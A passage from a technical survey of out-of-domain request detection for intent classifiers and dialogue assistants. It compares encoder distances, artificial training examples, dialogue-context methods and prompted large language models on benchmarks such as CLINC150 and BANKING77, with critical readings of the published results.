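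Encoders used without fine-tuning also differ in their earlier training. RoBERTa learned only to fill in missing words, while MiniLM, the encoder in the multi-cluster method, had also learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together. That may be why MiniLM could detect held-out banking intents without further training. When Xu, Kang and Lü replaced it with the language model SmolLM-135M, the OOD F1 on BANKING77 fell from 86.5 to 55.4. A sentence encoder is therefore the better starting point for a team that prefers not to fine-tune.

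A system could also compute two distances, one with the original encoder to detect far OOD requests and one with the fine-tuned encoder to detect near ones. It would have to run both encoders, and the threshold for the original encoder would need to be lenient enough to accept supported requests with unusual wording.

### Detection without intent labels

Teams whose in-domain requests aren't labeled by intent can still use Mahalanobis distance with a single mean for all requests, but this loses information. If the two intents in the earlier example have the same number of requests, their overall mean is (2, 0). A request at that point would score zero, the most in-domain score possible, although it lies halfway between the intents and may belong to neither.

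Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between using a single mean and using one mean per intent, and the single mean was more robust when they reduced the training data. But they had already trained their encoder on the intent labels, so the result does not show that a team can do without those labels.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) addresses the case where the in-domain training texts have no labels. It adapts the encoder to these texts and uses Mahalanobis distances as input features for a separate detector. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested a version of this method with distances from every layer of BERT. Its average macro-F1 on CLINC150 was 61.3, against 84.1 for ADB. They had adapted it to a task that also requires naming the intent, and used a fixed setting for how much to reject, so the original may do better on the task it was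 designed for.

Another approach uses clusters in place of the missing intent labels. Jin, Gao and colleagues, in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection Without In-Domain Labels*, combine clustering with contrastive training. They report that this clearly outperforms likelihood scores, the obvious choice when there are no labels, and can compete with methods that use labels. But if the clusters group requests by phrasing, with polite questions in one and short commands in another, contrastive training will sharpen a distinction unrelated to what the system supports.

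## Training on artificial out-of-domain examples

Every detector in the last two sections learns only from supported requests, so its training data contain no examples to reject. Artificial OOD examples provide these without requiring real OOD requests. Researchers generate them as text, create them by mixing the vectors of supported requests, or take them from other corpora. The method depends on the artificial examples resembling the OOD requests that users will later send, which a team without real OOD requests cannot check.

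### Two losses

The more direct way is to add class K+1. The N supported requests keep their intents, the M artificial examples all get the label K+1, and the classifier minimises the usual loss over both:

L = −(1/(N + M)) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

The classifier learns from the artificial examples when to predict the extra class, K+1, and the system rejects a request when that class has the highest probability.

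The alternative keeps K outputs and demands uncertainty about the artificial examples. Zheng and colleagues use this loss, in which H is the entropy of the K intent probabilities:

L = −mean over supported requests of log p(y | x) − α × mean over artificial examples of H(p(· | x))

The weight α is set to 1. Suppose the model gives an artificial sentence probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for three intents. The entropy is then 0.39. The second term is lowest when all three probabilities are 1/3 and the entropy is 1.10, so training pushes the model's confidence on this sentence from 0.9 towards 0.33. The system still needs a confidence threshold, but OOD requests should now fall further below it.

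### Generated sentences

Zheng and colleagues wanted artificial examples that look like supported requests but match no intent. They give the example of a phone without Bluetooth whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The phone's assistant supports many requests of the form "turn on … please", so an ordinary classifier may be confident about this one too. Their generator works in three steps:

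1. An autoencoder learns to turn a supported request into a vector, called a code, and to rebuild the request from it.
2. A generator turns random noise into codes, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from the codes of real requests. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, so its codes should decode into sentences that resemble supported requests.
3. An auxiliary classifier assigns intents to the decoded sentences. The generator also learns to make this classifier's probabilities as equal as possible.

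On CLINC150, the artificial examples included "Please obtain French", "How can make my phone get" and "What meetings can I schedule there". The last is close to a supported request. The auxiliary classifier measures only uncertainty, and it can be uncertain about supported requests too.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant. For Bixby, they held out 310 of 1,310 intents as near OOD and used chitchat and nonsense from user logs as far OOD. The table shows AUROC in percent for softmax confidence from the same convolutional network.

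| Artificial examples in training | CLINC150 | Bixby, near | Bixby, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 72.7 | 88.4 |
| Supported requests with random word changes | 94.0 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| Generated sentences | 95.4 | 73.8 | 98.5 |

The generator added ten points on far OOD requests but only about one on near ones, which it was meant to help with. Randomly replacing about half the words in supported requests, which takes no generator, gave most of the gain on far requests. However, the near test was unusually hard because the Bixby classifier sorted requests into 67 broad domains instead of intents, so a held-out request could fit one of its classes well.

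They also had 20,000 unlabelled utterances from Bixby's logs, a mixture of supported and unsupported requests. Training the autoencoder on these as well raised the near AUROC to 75.9. Using the same utterances directly as artificial OOD examples lowered it to 33.7, far worse than chance. Presumably most of them were supported requests, so training taught the model to be uncertain about requests it should accept.

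Marek, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *OodGAN*, tried to reproduce the CLINC150 result but got an AUROC of 88.8, below both the published 95.4 and the 90.9 that their own classifier reached without artificial examples. They attribute the failure to the autoencoder, which restored only 0.37% of words correctly. An autoencoder that poor can't produce usable sentences, so the result mainly suggests that the method is hard to train.

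OodGAN omits the autoencoder. Its generator writes a sentence word by word and is trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for fooling a discriminator and another for producing high entropy in an intent classifier. When Marek and colleagues added the two rewards, the generator sometimes repeated a single sentence, so they alternated the rewards instead. They then filtered out duplicates and sentences too similar to supported requests, but some doubtful examples remained. One of their published OOD examples is "Remind me of my 4pm and Game of Thrones alarm", for a system that supports reminders and alarms.

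| Training | ROSTD, AUROC | ROSTD, FPR@95 | CLINC150, AUROC | CLINC150, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artificial examples | 97.6 | 8.1 | 90.9 | 28.1 |
| OodGAN sentences | 99.0 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 26.1 |

The gain from artificial examples is large on ROSTD and small on CLINC150. Marek and colleagues report a 28% relative improvement in FPR@95 on CLINC150, but they measure it against their failed reproduction. The improvement is about 7% over the same classifier trained without artificial examples.

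OutFlip, another method from 2021, replaces words more selectively. It turns supported requests into OOD ones by adapting HotFlip, an attack that uses a classifier's gradients to choose word replacements. Changing "send 200 euros to my landlord" to "send 200 photos to my landlord" would be a good replacement because the sentence keeps its form but the bank can't carry out the request. Changing "euros" to "pounds" would produce a supported request wrongly labeled OOD.

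A large language model can write fluent examples without any of this training. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, the source of the ChatGPT test sets described earlier, also reports that adding ChatGPT-generated requests to the training data improved detection of both near and ordinary OOD requests. However, a generated request may be one the system supports, and adding it to class K+1 unchecked teaches the classifier to reject requests it should accept. Marín's method avoids this risk by removing the correct option from the list, which guarantees that no remaining option fits.

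### Mixed vectors and borrowed sentences

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, skip text altogether for most of their artificial examples. They take the vectors a and b of two requests with different intents and mix them:

h = θa + (1 − θ)b

with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The mixture gets the label K+1.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with a balance request at a = (4, 0) and a transfer request at b = (0, 0). With θ = 0.5, the mixture is (2, 0). If lost-card requests lie around (2, 3), no supported request is near the mixture and the label K+1 is reasonable. If they lie around (2, 0), training on the mixture teaches the classifier to reject lost-card requests. A θ close to 0 or 1 can also produce a wrong label. With θ = 0.05, the mixture is (0.2, 0), which is almost certainly a transfer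 request but is still labelled K+1.

With more coordinates, a mixture is less likely to land inside a third intent. If three intents have means of length 1 at right angles to each other, roughly as Podolskiy and colleagues found for CLINC150 after fine-tuning, the midpoint of two means is 0.71 from each of them and 1.22 from the third. Mixtures should land inside a third intent more often in BANKING77, where many intents are nearly alike. Zhan and colleagues saw accuracy on BANKING77 drop when they used 5,000 mixtures per training batch, and they suspect that some mixtures landed inside supported intents. But each batch had only 100 supported requests, so 98% of the examples carried the label K+1, and that imbalance could also explain the drop.

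Zhan and colleagues present their method as free of thresholds because the classifier itself chooses class K+1. Instead of a threshold, though, a team must choose the mix of training examples, which generally affects how readily the classifier rejects requests. Zhan and colleagues usually use batches of 100 supported requests, 100 borrowed sentences and 400 mixtures. They chose these proportions by experiment, within the limits of their graphics card's memory.

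The borrowed sentences come from a pool of about half a million, drawn from SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and from Yelp and IMDB reviews. Because these sentences are so different from customer requests, they might teach a classifier to reject only far OOD requests. Zhan and colleagues trained on each kind of artificial example separately, so we can use their results to check this. These are their results on CLINC150 with 75% of intents known.

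| Artificial examples | Accuracy over all classes | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | – |
| Borrowed sentences only | 69.6% | 48.3 |
| Mixtures only | 84.2% | 80.4 |
| Both | 88.1% | 86.3 |

The classifier in the first row cannot reject anything, so its accuracy is the share of test requests that are supported and correctly classified. The test has about 2,300 OOD requests. If the borrowed sentences left in-domain accuracy unchanged, the classifier in the second row must have caught roughly 700 of them to raise accuracy by 12 points. About half of the OOD requests are CLINC150's own 1,200 OOD queries, many on unrelated topics. Even if all 700 came from that group, the classifier missed about 500 other queries in it.

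Borrowed sentences alone fail on many far OOD requests too, probably because the classifier learns to reject encyclopedia questions and reviews, whereas even a far OOD request sounds like something said to an assistant. The Wikipedia sentences in Larson and colleagues' experiment did not improve OOD recall either.

Still, borrowed sentences add six points of OOD F1 once the mixtures are in place. A mixture always lies on the line between two supported requests, so mixtures cover the gaps between intents but nothing beyond them. Borrowed sentences can supply vectors from outside. Their exact source hardly matters. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the large pool with BANKING77 or StackOverflow sentences, accuracy was 87.2% or 87.5% instead of 88.1%.

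The full method's performance relative to detectors trained without artificial examples depends on who ran the comparison. The table shows OOD F1 with 75% of intents known. The last two columns come from *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024), which used a shared benchmark platform.

| Dataset | Zhan and colleagues' own result | Same method on the platform | ADB on the platform |
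|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| BANKING77 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| StackOverflow | 65.4 | 45.2 | 74.1 |

ADB, which learns a sphere around each intent, uses no artificial examples and performs best on all three datasets. Its lead on BANKING77 is the most relevant to near-OOD requests, because held-out banking intents are what mixtures should resemble.

### DROID and the number of artificial examples

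*DROID* trains on both mixtures and borrowed sentences, and uses two sentence encoders. The Universal Sentence Encoder is a general-purpose model, while TSDAE learns by restoring damaged sentences and was trained further on unlabelled CLINC150 text. Both encoders stay fixed while the classifier learns. Small networks reduce each encoder's vector to 256 numbers, and another network turns the combined 512 numbers into K+1 probabilities. About 1.56 million parameters need training, compared with 125 million for Zhan and colleagues' method.

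In each training round, DROID adds 500 SQuAD questions and 500 mixtures of these combined vectors. It also gives the fallback reply to any request whose highest class probability is below 0.7, even if the top class is an intent.

With 75% of intents known, the reported OOD F1 is 92.5 on CLINC150, 91.2 on BANKING77 and 90.1 on StackOverflow. The best competitor, a refinement of ADB, scores 86.0, 69.4 and 74.6. The 22-point lead on BANKING77 is not reliable evidence that artificial examples help, because the test adds CLINC150's OOD queries to the held-out banking intents. The published data summary also lists requests from the held-out intents under training.

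An ablation varied the number of artificial examples. The table shows its results on BANKING77 with 100 or 500 examples of each kind per training round, and with the classifier trained on either a fifth or all of the labelled requests.

| Labels used | Intents known | In-domain F1, 100 each | In-domain F1, 500 each | OOD F1, 100 each | OOD F1, 500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 86.63 | 80.15 | 94.51 | 92.76 |
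| 20% | 75% | 82.19 | 79.39 | 85.83 | 87.60 |
| 100% | 25% | 89.15 | 90.82 | 94.18 | 95.55 |
| 100% | 75% | 88.01 | 90.07 | 86.28 | 90.49 |

When all the labels were used, adding more artificial examples improved both measures a little. When only a fifth of the labels were used, adding more lowered in-domain F1, by more than six points when only 25% of intents were known. In that setting, the training set had roughly 420 supported requests, compared with 1,000 artificial examples per round. A team with few labelled requests should therefore start with a small number of artificial examples.

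The experiment can't show which kind of artificial example helped, because the numbers of both kinds always rose together. *DROID* nevertheless credits the mixtures with tightening the regions around the supported intents. Small differences in the table also deserve little weight, because what appears to be the same configuration (all labels, 25% of intents known and 500 examples of each kind) has an in-domain F1 of 90.82 in the ablation and 85.04 in the main results.

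The encoder made a much larger difference. With 500 examples of each kind and 25% of intents known, the Universal Sentence Encoder alone gave an in-domain F1 of 52.74, while using both encoders together gave 90.82. DROID's high scores may therefore come more from its encoders than from its artificial examples.

Zawbaa and colleagues developed the earlier version of the same system. They tried between 50 and 4,000 borrowed sentences and between 50 and 16,000 mixtures, found that too many mixtures made results worse, and settled on about 500 of each.

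### Out-of-domain turns in a conversation

In a longer conversation, an OOD request can cause errors even after the system has replied to it. Shalyminov and Lee (2018), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Dialog Systems in a Data-Efficient Way*, studied this with Hybrid Code Networks (HCNs), which choose the system's next action from the conversation so far. After each user turn t, the network updates a summary h of the dialogue:

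h_t = LSTM(h_{t−1}, [x_t; a_{t−1}; s_t])

The LSTM is a recurrent network, x_t represents the user's words, a_{t−1} is the system's previous action, and s_t holds facts such as whether the user has named a price range. Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant, then asks when the next bus leaves, then says "in the west part of town". The bus question changes h, the network's summary of the dialogue, and the network has to use that changed summary to interpret the third turn. The fallback reply is also an input, as the previous action, although no such action appeared in training.

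For their test, Shalyminov and Lee took bAbI Dialog Task 6, a set of real conversations with a restaurant-search system, and inserted real user requests about travel, weather, calendars, navigation and buses. A sequence of these out-of-domain requests started at any turn with probability 0.2 and continued after each inserted turn with probability 0.4. When the user returned to restaurants, an apology such as "so sorry man" came before the supported request, and the system had to ignore the apology and handle the request.

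Their remedy is turn dropout. During training, they replace the user's words in randomly chosen turns with random words from the vocabulary, make the fallback reply the correct action for those turns, and leave the rest of the dialogue unchanged. This trains the network both to reject a strange turn and to continue the dialogue afterwards. The table shows the percentage of turns for which the system chose the right action. "Variational HCN" is a version with a different encoder for the user's words.

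| Model | Clean dialogues | Altered dialogues | OOD turns only | Supported turns with an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCN | 55.7 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 45.5 |
| HCN, turn dropout | 56.3 | 57.5 | 75.4 | 25.7 |
| Variational HCN | 53.3 | 41.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Variational HCN, turn dropout | 56.5 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 40.7 |

Turn dropout did not reduce these two models' accuracy on clean dialogues, though a third model lost 2.6 points. The basic HCN even scores higher on the altered dialogues than on the clean ones, because it gets OOD turns right more often than ordinary turns. But its accuracy on supported requests that contain an apology fell from 45.5% to 25.7%. It learned to reject strings of random words, and apparently it also rejects many supported requests that contain a few unfamiliar words.

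The 75.4% on OOD turns is probably too high. The vocabulary included every word in the OOD test requests, and turn dropout drew its random words from that vocabulary. Words about flights or the weather could therefore appear in training only in turns with a fallback label. Developers of a real system cannot know in advance which words its users' OOD requests will contain.

In *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance Handling with Counterfeit Data Augmentation*, Lee and Shalyminov (2019) insert new turns instead of overwriting existing ones. They first train an autoencoder on supported utterances and give its reconstruction score to the network as an extra input. A high score marks unusual text. Each inserted "counterfeit" turn copies the context of the turn it precedes and takes its words from a random user utterance in the same dialogue. Its reconstruction score is a random number between the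 highest score in the training data and 30, and its correct action is the fallback reply. Because the words are ordinary restaurant talk, the network has to learn from the score and from how badly the utterance fits the conversation.

They compared this with a plain HCN and with a separate rule that rejects any utterance scoring higher than the maximum score in training. The table shows how often the system ranked the right action first for restaurant search, and how often it ranked the right action in the top three for the other two tasks.

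| Method | Restaurant search, clean | Altered | Table booking, clean | Altered | Cinema tickets, clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCN | 53.4 | 42.0 | 58.9 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 27.1 |
| Separate rule | 31.3 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 55.4 | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| Counterfeit turns | 55.0 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 64.5 | 45.1 | 52.8 |

The model trained with counterfeit turns has a convolutional encoder for the user's words, which the plain HCN lacks, so part of the improvement on clean dialogues may come from the encoder.

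A rough estimate from the first row attributes most of the drop in accuracy to the OOD turns themselves rather than to harm to later turns. In restaurant search, the average dialogue grew from 22.1 to 27.3 turns, so OOD turns made up about 19% of the altered version. An HCN that never gives the fallback reply gets all of those wrong, which alone would lower its accuracy from 53.4% to about 43.2%. Measured accuracy was 42.0%, so accuracy on supported turns fell only slightly. In cinema tickets, the same calculation predicts 32.0%, but measured accuracy was 27.1%, which means that accuracy on supported turns fell from 41% to about 35%. Some of that loss comes from the apologies, so the change in the dialogue summary explains at most a few points.

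The benefit of context is clearer for detection. Lee and Shalyminov tried several thresholds for the separate rule on real OOD utterances in restaurant search, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even with the best threshold, the rule's OOD F1 was 63.9, compared with 70.4 for the network trained on counterfeit turns. Varying the rate of counterfeit turns from 5% to 30% made little difference, and the network's F1 stayed between 69.7 and 75.6.

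### Growing a training set from real examples

*GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) starts with a small set of real out-of-domain (OOD) examples, equal in number to 1% of the in-domain training set, or about 220 for STAR, a collection of task-oriented dialogues. For each of these seeds, GOLD finds similar sentences in an outside corpus and replaces a user utterance in the seed dialogue with one of them. It keeps the new dialogue if at least two of three ordinary detectors classify it as OOD. GOLD collects 24 new examples per seed and trains a classifier to separate OOD dialogues from supported ones.

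Chen and Yu argue that the seeds are not an exclusive advantage, because other methods also use OOD examples to tune thresholds. That is partly fair, but tuning a threshold sets only one number, while a classifier trained on 220 real examples can learn what unsupported requests look like. GOLD and its successors therefore belong with supervised detection, even though they need few labels, and a team with no OOD requests cannot use them.

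On STAR, GOLD's AUROC was 86.8, against 80.0 for the best detector without seeds. With random sentences in place of similar ones it was still 85.3, so the matching step adds little. The choice of corpus matters more. Chen and Yu label the following STAR scores AUROC, but their size fits AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. GOLD scored 38.9 with questions from Quora and 27.2 with medical questions, which are much further from the system's topics. The best detector without seeds had an AUPR of 31.8, so text from too remote a source can cancel the benefit of having real examples. Unlabelled utterances from STAR itself did worst, at 21.9, probably because many of them were requests the system supports.

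Ma and Makino (2023), in *Self Data Augmentation for Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogues*, object that GOLD's dialogues make little sense. Their method, SILVER, starts from the same seeds but takes replacement utterances from the system's own supported dialogues. It skips the four utterances most similar to the original, because they would change the dialogue too little, and chooses among the next twelve. A set of decision trees selects the dialogues that look OOD, and these become seeds for the next round. On STAR, the number of examples grew from 218 to 3,937 and then 8,851.

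Human judges rated 50 dialogues from each method. They found 68% of SILVER's dialogues natural, compared with 8% of GOLD's, and judged 88% of SILVER's and 74% of GOLD's to be truly OOD. So about one in eight of SILVER's training examples and one in four of GOLD's may have the wrong label. On STAR, SILVER's AUROC was 89.9, three points above GOLD's, but its AUPR was slightly lower (42.1 against 44.5). GOLD's much less natural dialogues thus reduced its performance surprisingly little.

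SILVER's replacement step cannot work on ROSTD because each example is a single sentence. Replacing it with a supported sentence produces a supported request, which the selection step discards. Ma and Makino report that almost no new examples remained, so their classifier must have learned almost entirely from the roughly 300 seeds. It still reached an AUROC of 99.7 and a false rejection rate of 0.22% at 95% OOD recall. GOLD, with 24 artificial examples per seed, had 99.9 and 0.17%, and OodGAN, with no real examples, had 99.0 and 2.59%. On this dataset, a few hundred real OOD sentences gave better results than the tens of thousands that OodGAN generated.

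## Prompting a large language model with the list of supported intents

A large language model (LLM) can determine whether a request matches an intent without being trained on that intent. Developers list the supported intents in a prompt and allow the model to answer that none of them fits. Detection is zero-shot if the prompt contains no example requests, and few-shot if it contains a few for each intent.

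### From the prompt to a decision

For the banking assistant with three intents, the prompt might be:

> You sort requests to a bank's assistant. It supports these intents:
>
> transfer: send money to another person or account
>
> balance: find out how much money is in an account
>
> lost_card: report a lost or stolen card
>
> Reply with one intent name and nothing else. If the request asks for something not on the list, reply "none".
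>
> Request: open a joint account with my sister

The correct answer is "none", and the assistant then gives its fallback reply. A program has to match the model's text to one of the four allowed answers. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) converts the text to lower case, removes articles and punctuation, and requires an exact match.

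In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT all 150 CLINC150 intents, and about 8.5% of its replies were neither a listed intent nor "unknown". For example, it labelled a question about how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100 as "math". Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, but a program that treats every unlisted reply as a rejection would have correctly rejected the request.

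The lenient rule can hide a model's failure to answer. Ganesh and colleagues limited replies to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one small reasoning model used them all before giving an answer, so its accuracy on one dataset was zero. Under that rule, it would have appeared to catch every OOD request.

Sali and Toraman avoid the problem by presenting each intent as a tool (a function the model can call) and adding a tool called "fallback". The model must call exactly one tool, so its reply is always valid, though it may be incorrect. This approach also suits dialogue agents that act through tools, because they can choose "fallback" when no other tool supports the request.

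A prompted model has to infer what each intent covers from the wording of the list, whereas a classifier learns it from training examples. Suppose the developers rename "balance" to "account" and describe it as "questions about the user's account". The joint-account request then fits the description, and the model can reasonably choose that intent, although the assistant can only read out a balance. Names alone are often ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models on MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 intents, and for 21 of them the most common error was labelling requests to play music as "music query". So many different models are unlikely to share a defect, which suggests that the names cause the error.

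### A label gives no score to threshold

When the model replies "none" or "transfer", developers get a decision but no score. Without a score they have no threshold to adjust, so each prompt yields only one out-of-domain recall and one false rejection rate.

AUROC then loses most of its meaning. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, computed it by scoring each LLM reply as 0 or 1. With only two possible scores, many pairs of requests tie, and each tie counts as half, which gives

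AUROC = (1 + OOD recall − false rejection rate) / 2

An LLM with a recall of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10% gets an AUROC of 0.85. A detector with a continuous score could have the same two rates at one threshold and still have a higher AUROC, because it also ranks the requests within the accepted and rejected groups. Arora and colleagues compared the LLMs with SetFit, a fine-tuned sentence encoder whose AUROC came from continuous scores, so their AUROC comparison puts the LLMs at a disadvantage.

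Developers can shift the balance between OOD precision and recall by rewording the prompt. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, compared two wordings on four open-weight LLMs. In the first, they asked for the request's class and added "If unsure, answer unknown." In the second, they asked directly whether the request was an outlier. Across three datasets, the second wording gave higher OOD recall but lower precision than the first.

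Rewording the prompt is a crude way to control OOD detection, however, because its effect is hard to predict from the wording alone. When Wang and colleagues tried five prompts on Llama-2-70B-Chat, OOD recall ranged from 28% to 49%. Moving the request to the front of the prompt lowered recall from 49% to 33% and also reduced in-domain accuracy. A team that compares prompts on labelled OOD requests is using those requests for tuning, even though it trains no model.

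Some models also output the probability of each token they generate, which could serve as a score. Ganesh and colleagues found that the reliability of this score varied widely between models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07 for one model and 0.77 for another. The probability of a whole label also depends on its length, so a long intent name can look less certain than a short one.

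Arora and colleagues instead compute a score from the model's internal vectors. They have the LLM choose a supported intent, then measure the cosine similarity between the request's vector and those of that intent's training examples. With the small model Mistral-7B, OOD recall on Curekart, one of the HINT3 chatbots, rose from 38% to 78%, but in-domain accuracy fell from 86% to 74%. The method restores an adjustable threshold, but it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models do not usually give.

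### Claude Haiku 4.5 against RoBERTa on CLINC150

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Carson Rodrigues and Oysturn Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the CLINC150 intent names and let it answer "oos" (out-of-scope). They compared it with a RoBERTa classifier that had an extra class for OOD requests and was trained on 15,250 queries, 250 of them OOD. The first three columns of figures come from their results. The last two are calculated from those, using the precision implied by recall and F1 and the test set's 1,000 OOD and 4,500 in-domain requests.

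| System | In-domain accuracy | OOD recall | OOD F1 | OOD precision | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0 | 84% | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained with OOD queries | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0 | 98% | 0.2% |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the LLM abstains "far better" than RoBERTa at comparable in-domain accuracy, but Claude's in-domain accuracy was 6.8 points lower, which is a large gap to call comparable. Claude caught 275 more OOD requests than RoBERTa but handled 306 fewer in-domain requests correctly. It wrongly rejected about 158 in-domain requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa, and assigned the wrong intent in its other in-domain errors.

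Which system makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how many requests are OOD. At these error rates, the two are equally accurate when the share is about 20%. In CLINC150's test set it is 18%, and overall accuracy was almost equal (88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa). On traffic like that of the HINT3 chatbots, where at least 42% of messages were OOD, Claude would be clearly more accurate if its error rates stayed the same.

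The comparison also mixes how well each system tells OOD requests from supported ones with how readily it rejects requests. Only 1.6% of RoBERTa's training queries were OOD, so it had learned to use the extra class rarely. Rodrigues and Vas did not vary the threshold of either system. Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, trained without OOD queries, caught 95% of them at a false rejection rate of 6.8%, while Claude caught 86% at 3.5%. Neither result is better on both measures, and only a comparison at the same false rejection rate could show which system separates the requests better. The zero-shot result does show that an LLM can achieve rates in this range without training data.

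The advantage is clearer when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. As mentioned earlier, it scored 96.8% on its own app and zero on the other. Claude, given the relevant list each time, scored 94.3% and 93.9%. A team could retrain RoBERTa, but that requires labelled requests for every new app. A nearest-neighbour classifier with five examples per intent would need less labelling, but its accuracy was only 64.2% on the full CLINC150 test, including the OOD queries.

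Claude's median response time was 981 milliseconds, and one request in twenty took longer than 1.8 seconds. RoBERTa's median on a local machine was 2.4 milliseconds. At the list price, 1,000 requests to Claude cost $0.25. For most companies the delay will matter more than the price, especially on a telephone line, where callers notice a pause of a second.

### How the number and breadth of intents matter

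Older LLMs were much worse at rejecting OOD requests. Wang and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT zero-shot, with half of the intents held out. It detected 37% of OOD requests on CLINC150 and 22% on BANKING77, while UniNL, a fine-tuned encoder with a nearest-neighbour score, detected 80% and 78%.

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of supported intents while keeping 20 held-out intents as the OOD class. The table shows OOD recall in percent.

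| Supported intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

Part of the decline is because the task gets harder: a longer list is more likely to contain an intent that resembles an unsupported request. UniNL also declined, but by 14 points, while ChatGPT lost 41 with intent names only and 56 with examples.

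Examples helped a great deal when the list of intents was short. With 40 intents, five examples of each raised in-domain accuracy from 67% to 87% but left OOD recall almost unchanged. One example per intent gave a higher recall than five did, at 46%, probably because more examples give the model more ways to find a partial match. A stronger model did not solve the problem at the time either. On the test with 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4's in-domain accuracy was 13 points higher than ChatGPT's, but its recall was only one point higher.

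Arora and colleagues (2024) tested seven LLMs on the three HINT3 chatbots and three private shopping datasets from Amazon. Their prompts included a description of each intent and the training examples most similar to the request. The best model, Mistral Large, averaged 64% OOD recall, compared with 49% for SetFit trained with artificial OOD examples. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the settings that did best on the same requests. On the gaming chatbot Powerplay11, plain SetFit detected 80% of OOD requests, more than any of the LLMs.

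Arora and colleagues also studied the breadth of intents separately from their number. Starting from 20 narrow shopping intents, such as recommending a product by budget or by warranty, they merged up to five at random into one broader intent. They built lists of one to five such intents. The LLMs' AUROC fell as the intents became broader and as the list grew, and it fell more than SetFit's. They recommend narrow intents and short lists. These recommendations can conflict, because splitting a broad intent makes the list longer. Random merging probably exaggerates the effect of breadth because, unlike most real broad intents, a merged intent that covers budgets and warranties but not delivery times has no natural description.

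### Near OOD requests and the models of 2026

Sali and Toraman tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on near OOD requests from held-out intents. Half of the intents in each dataset were supported. Besides plain prompts, they used a two-step method in which a small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it, given up to 45 examples of that intent. This check used either a "balanced" prompt, meant to be neutral, or a more sceptical "OOD-focused" prompt.

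| Method | BANKING77, OOD recall | BANKING77, in-domain F1 | CLINC150, OOD recall | CLINC150, in-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fixed threshold | 42.5 | 92.7 | 56.0 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0 | 77.2 | 82.9 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 54.9 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 94.8 |
| Classifier, then balanced check | 62.7 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Classifier, then OOD-focused check | 84.0 | 89.7 | 99.4 | 90.5 |

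On both datasets, GPT-4o with intent names only caught more than twice as many out-of-domain (OOD) requests as ChatGPT had, although the test procedures differ in detail. Checking one proposed intent also avoids the long list of intents that earlier models handled poorly. The classifier's recall is low partly because its threshold is fixed.

The wording of the prompt can matter a lot, as the two checks show. On BANKING77, the sceptical prompt raised OOD recall by 21 points and lowered in-domain F1 by only three. On CLINC150, where the balanced prompt already caught nearly all OOD requests, the sceptical prompt raised recall by less than three points and lowered in-domain F1 by five. A team without OOD requests to test on could not have known which prompt suited its data.

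Marín tested newer models on 900 everyday requests and support tickets, each with a list of four to nine options plus "None of these". In half of the cases, none of the other options was correct. For the tickets, Marín created these cases by removing the ticket's own department from the list or replacing the ticket with an unrelated text. A "confident mistake" means choosing one of the other options with at least 0.9 confidence when none was correct. For the Claude and GPT models, the confidence is the figure given in their replies.

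| Model | Correct decisions | Confident mistakes | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 1.1% | 0.8 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3% | 0.9% | 2.1 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58.0% | 22.7% | 1.6 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9% | 26.0% | 2.3 s |
| Strands Decider 2B, an open decision model | 58.6% | 0.0% | 0.09 s |

Always answering "None of these" would have been right in 50% of cases, so 60% is a poor result. Support tickets are harder to sort than short commands, and the score combines wrong choices among the options with failures to reject, so the models' OOD recall can't be determined from it. The result still shows that high scores on CLINC150 do not carry over to every list of options.

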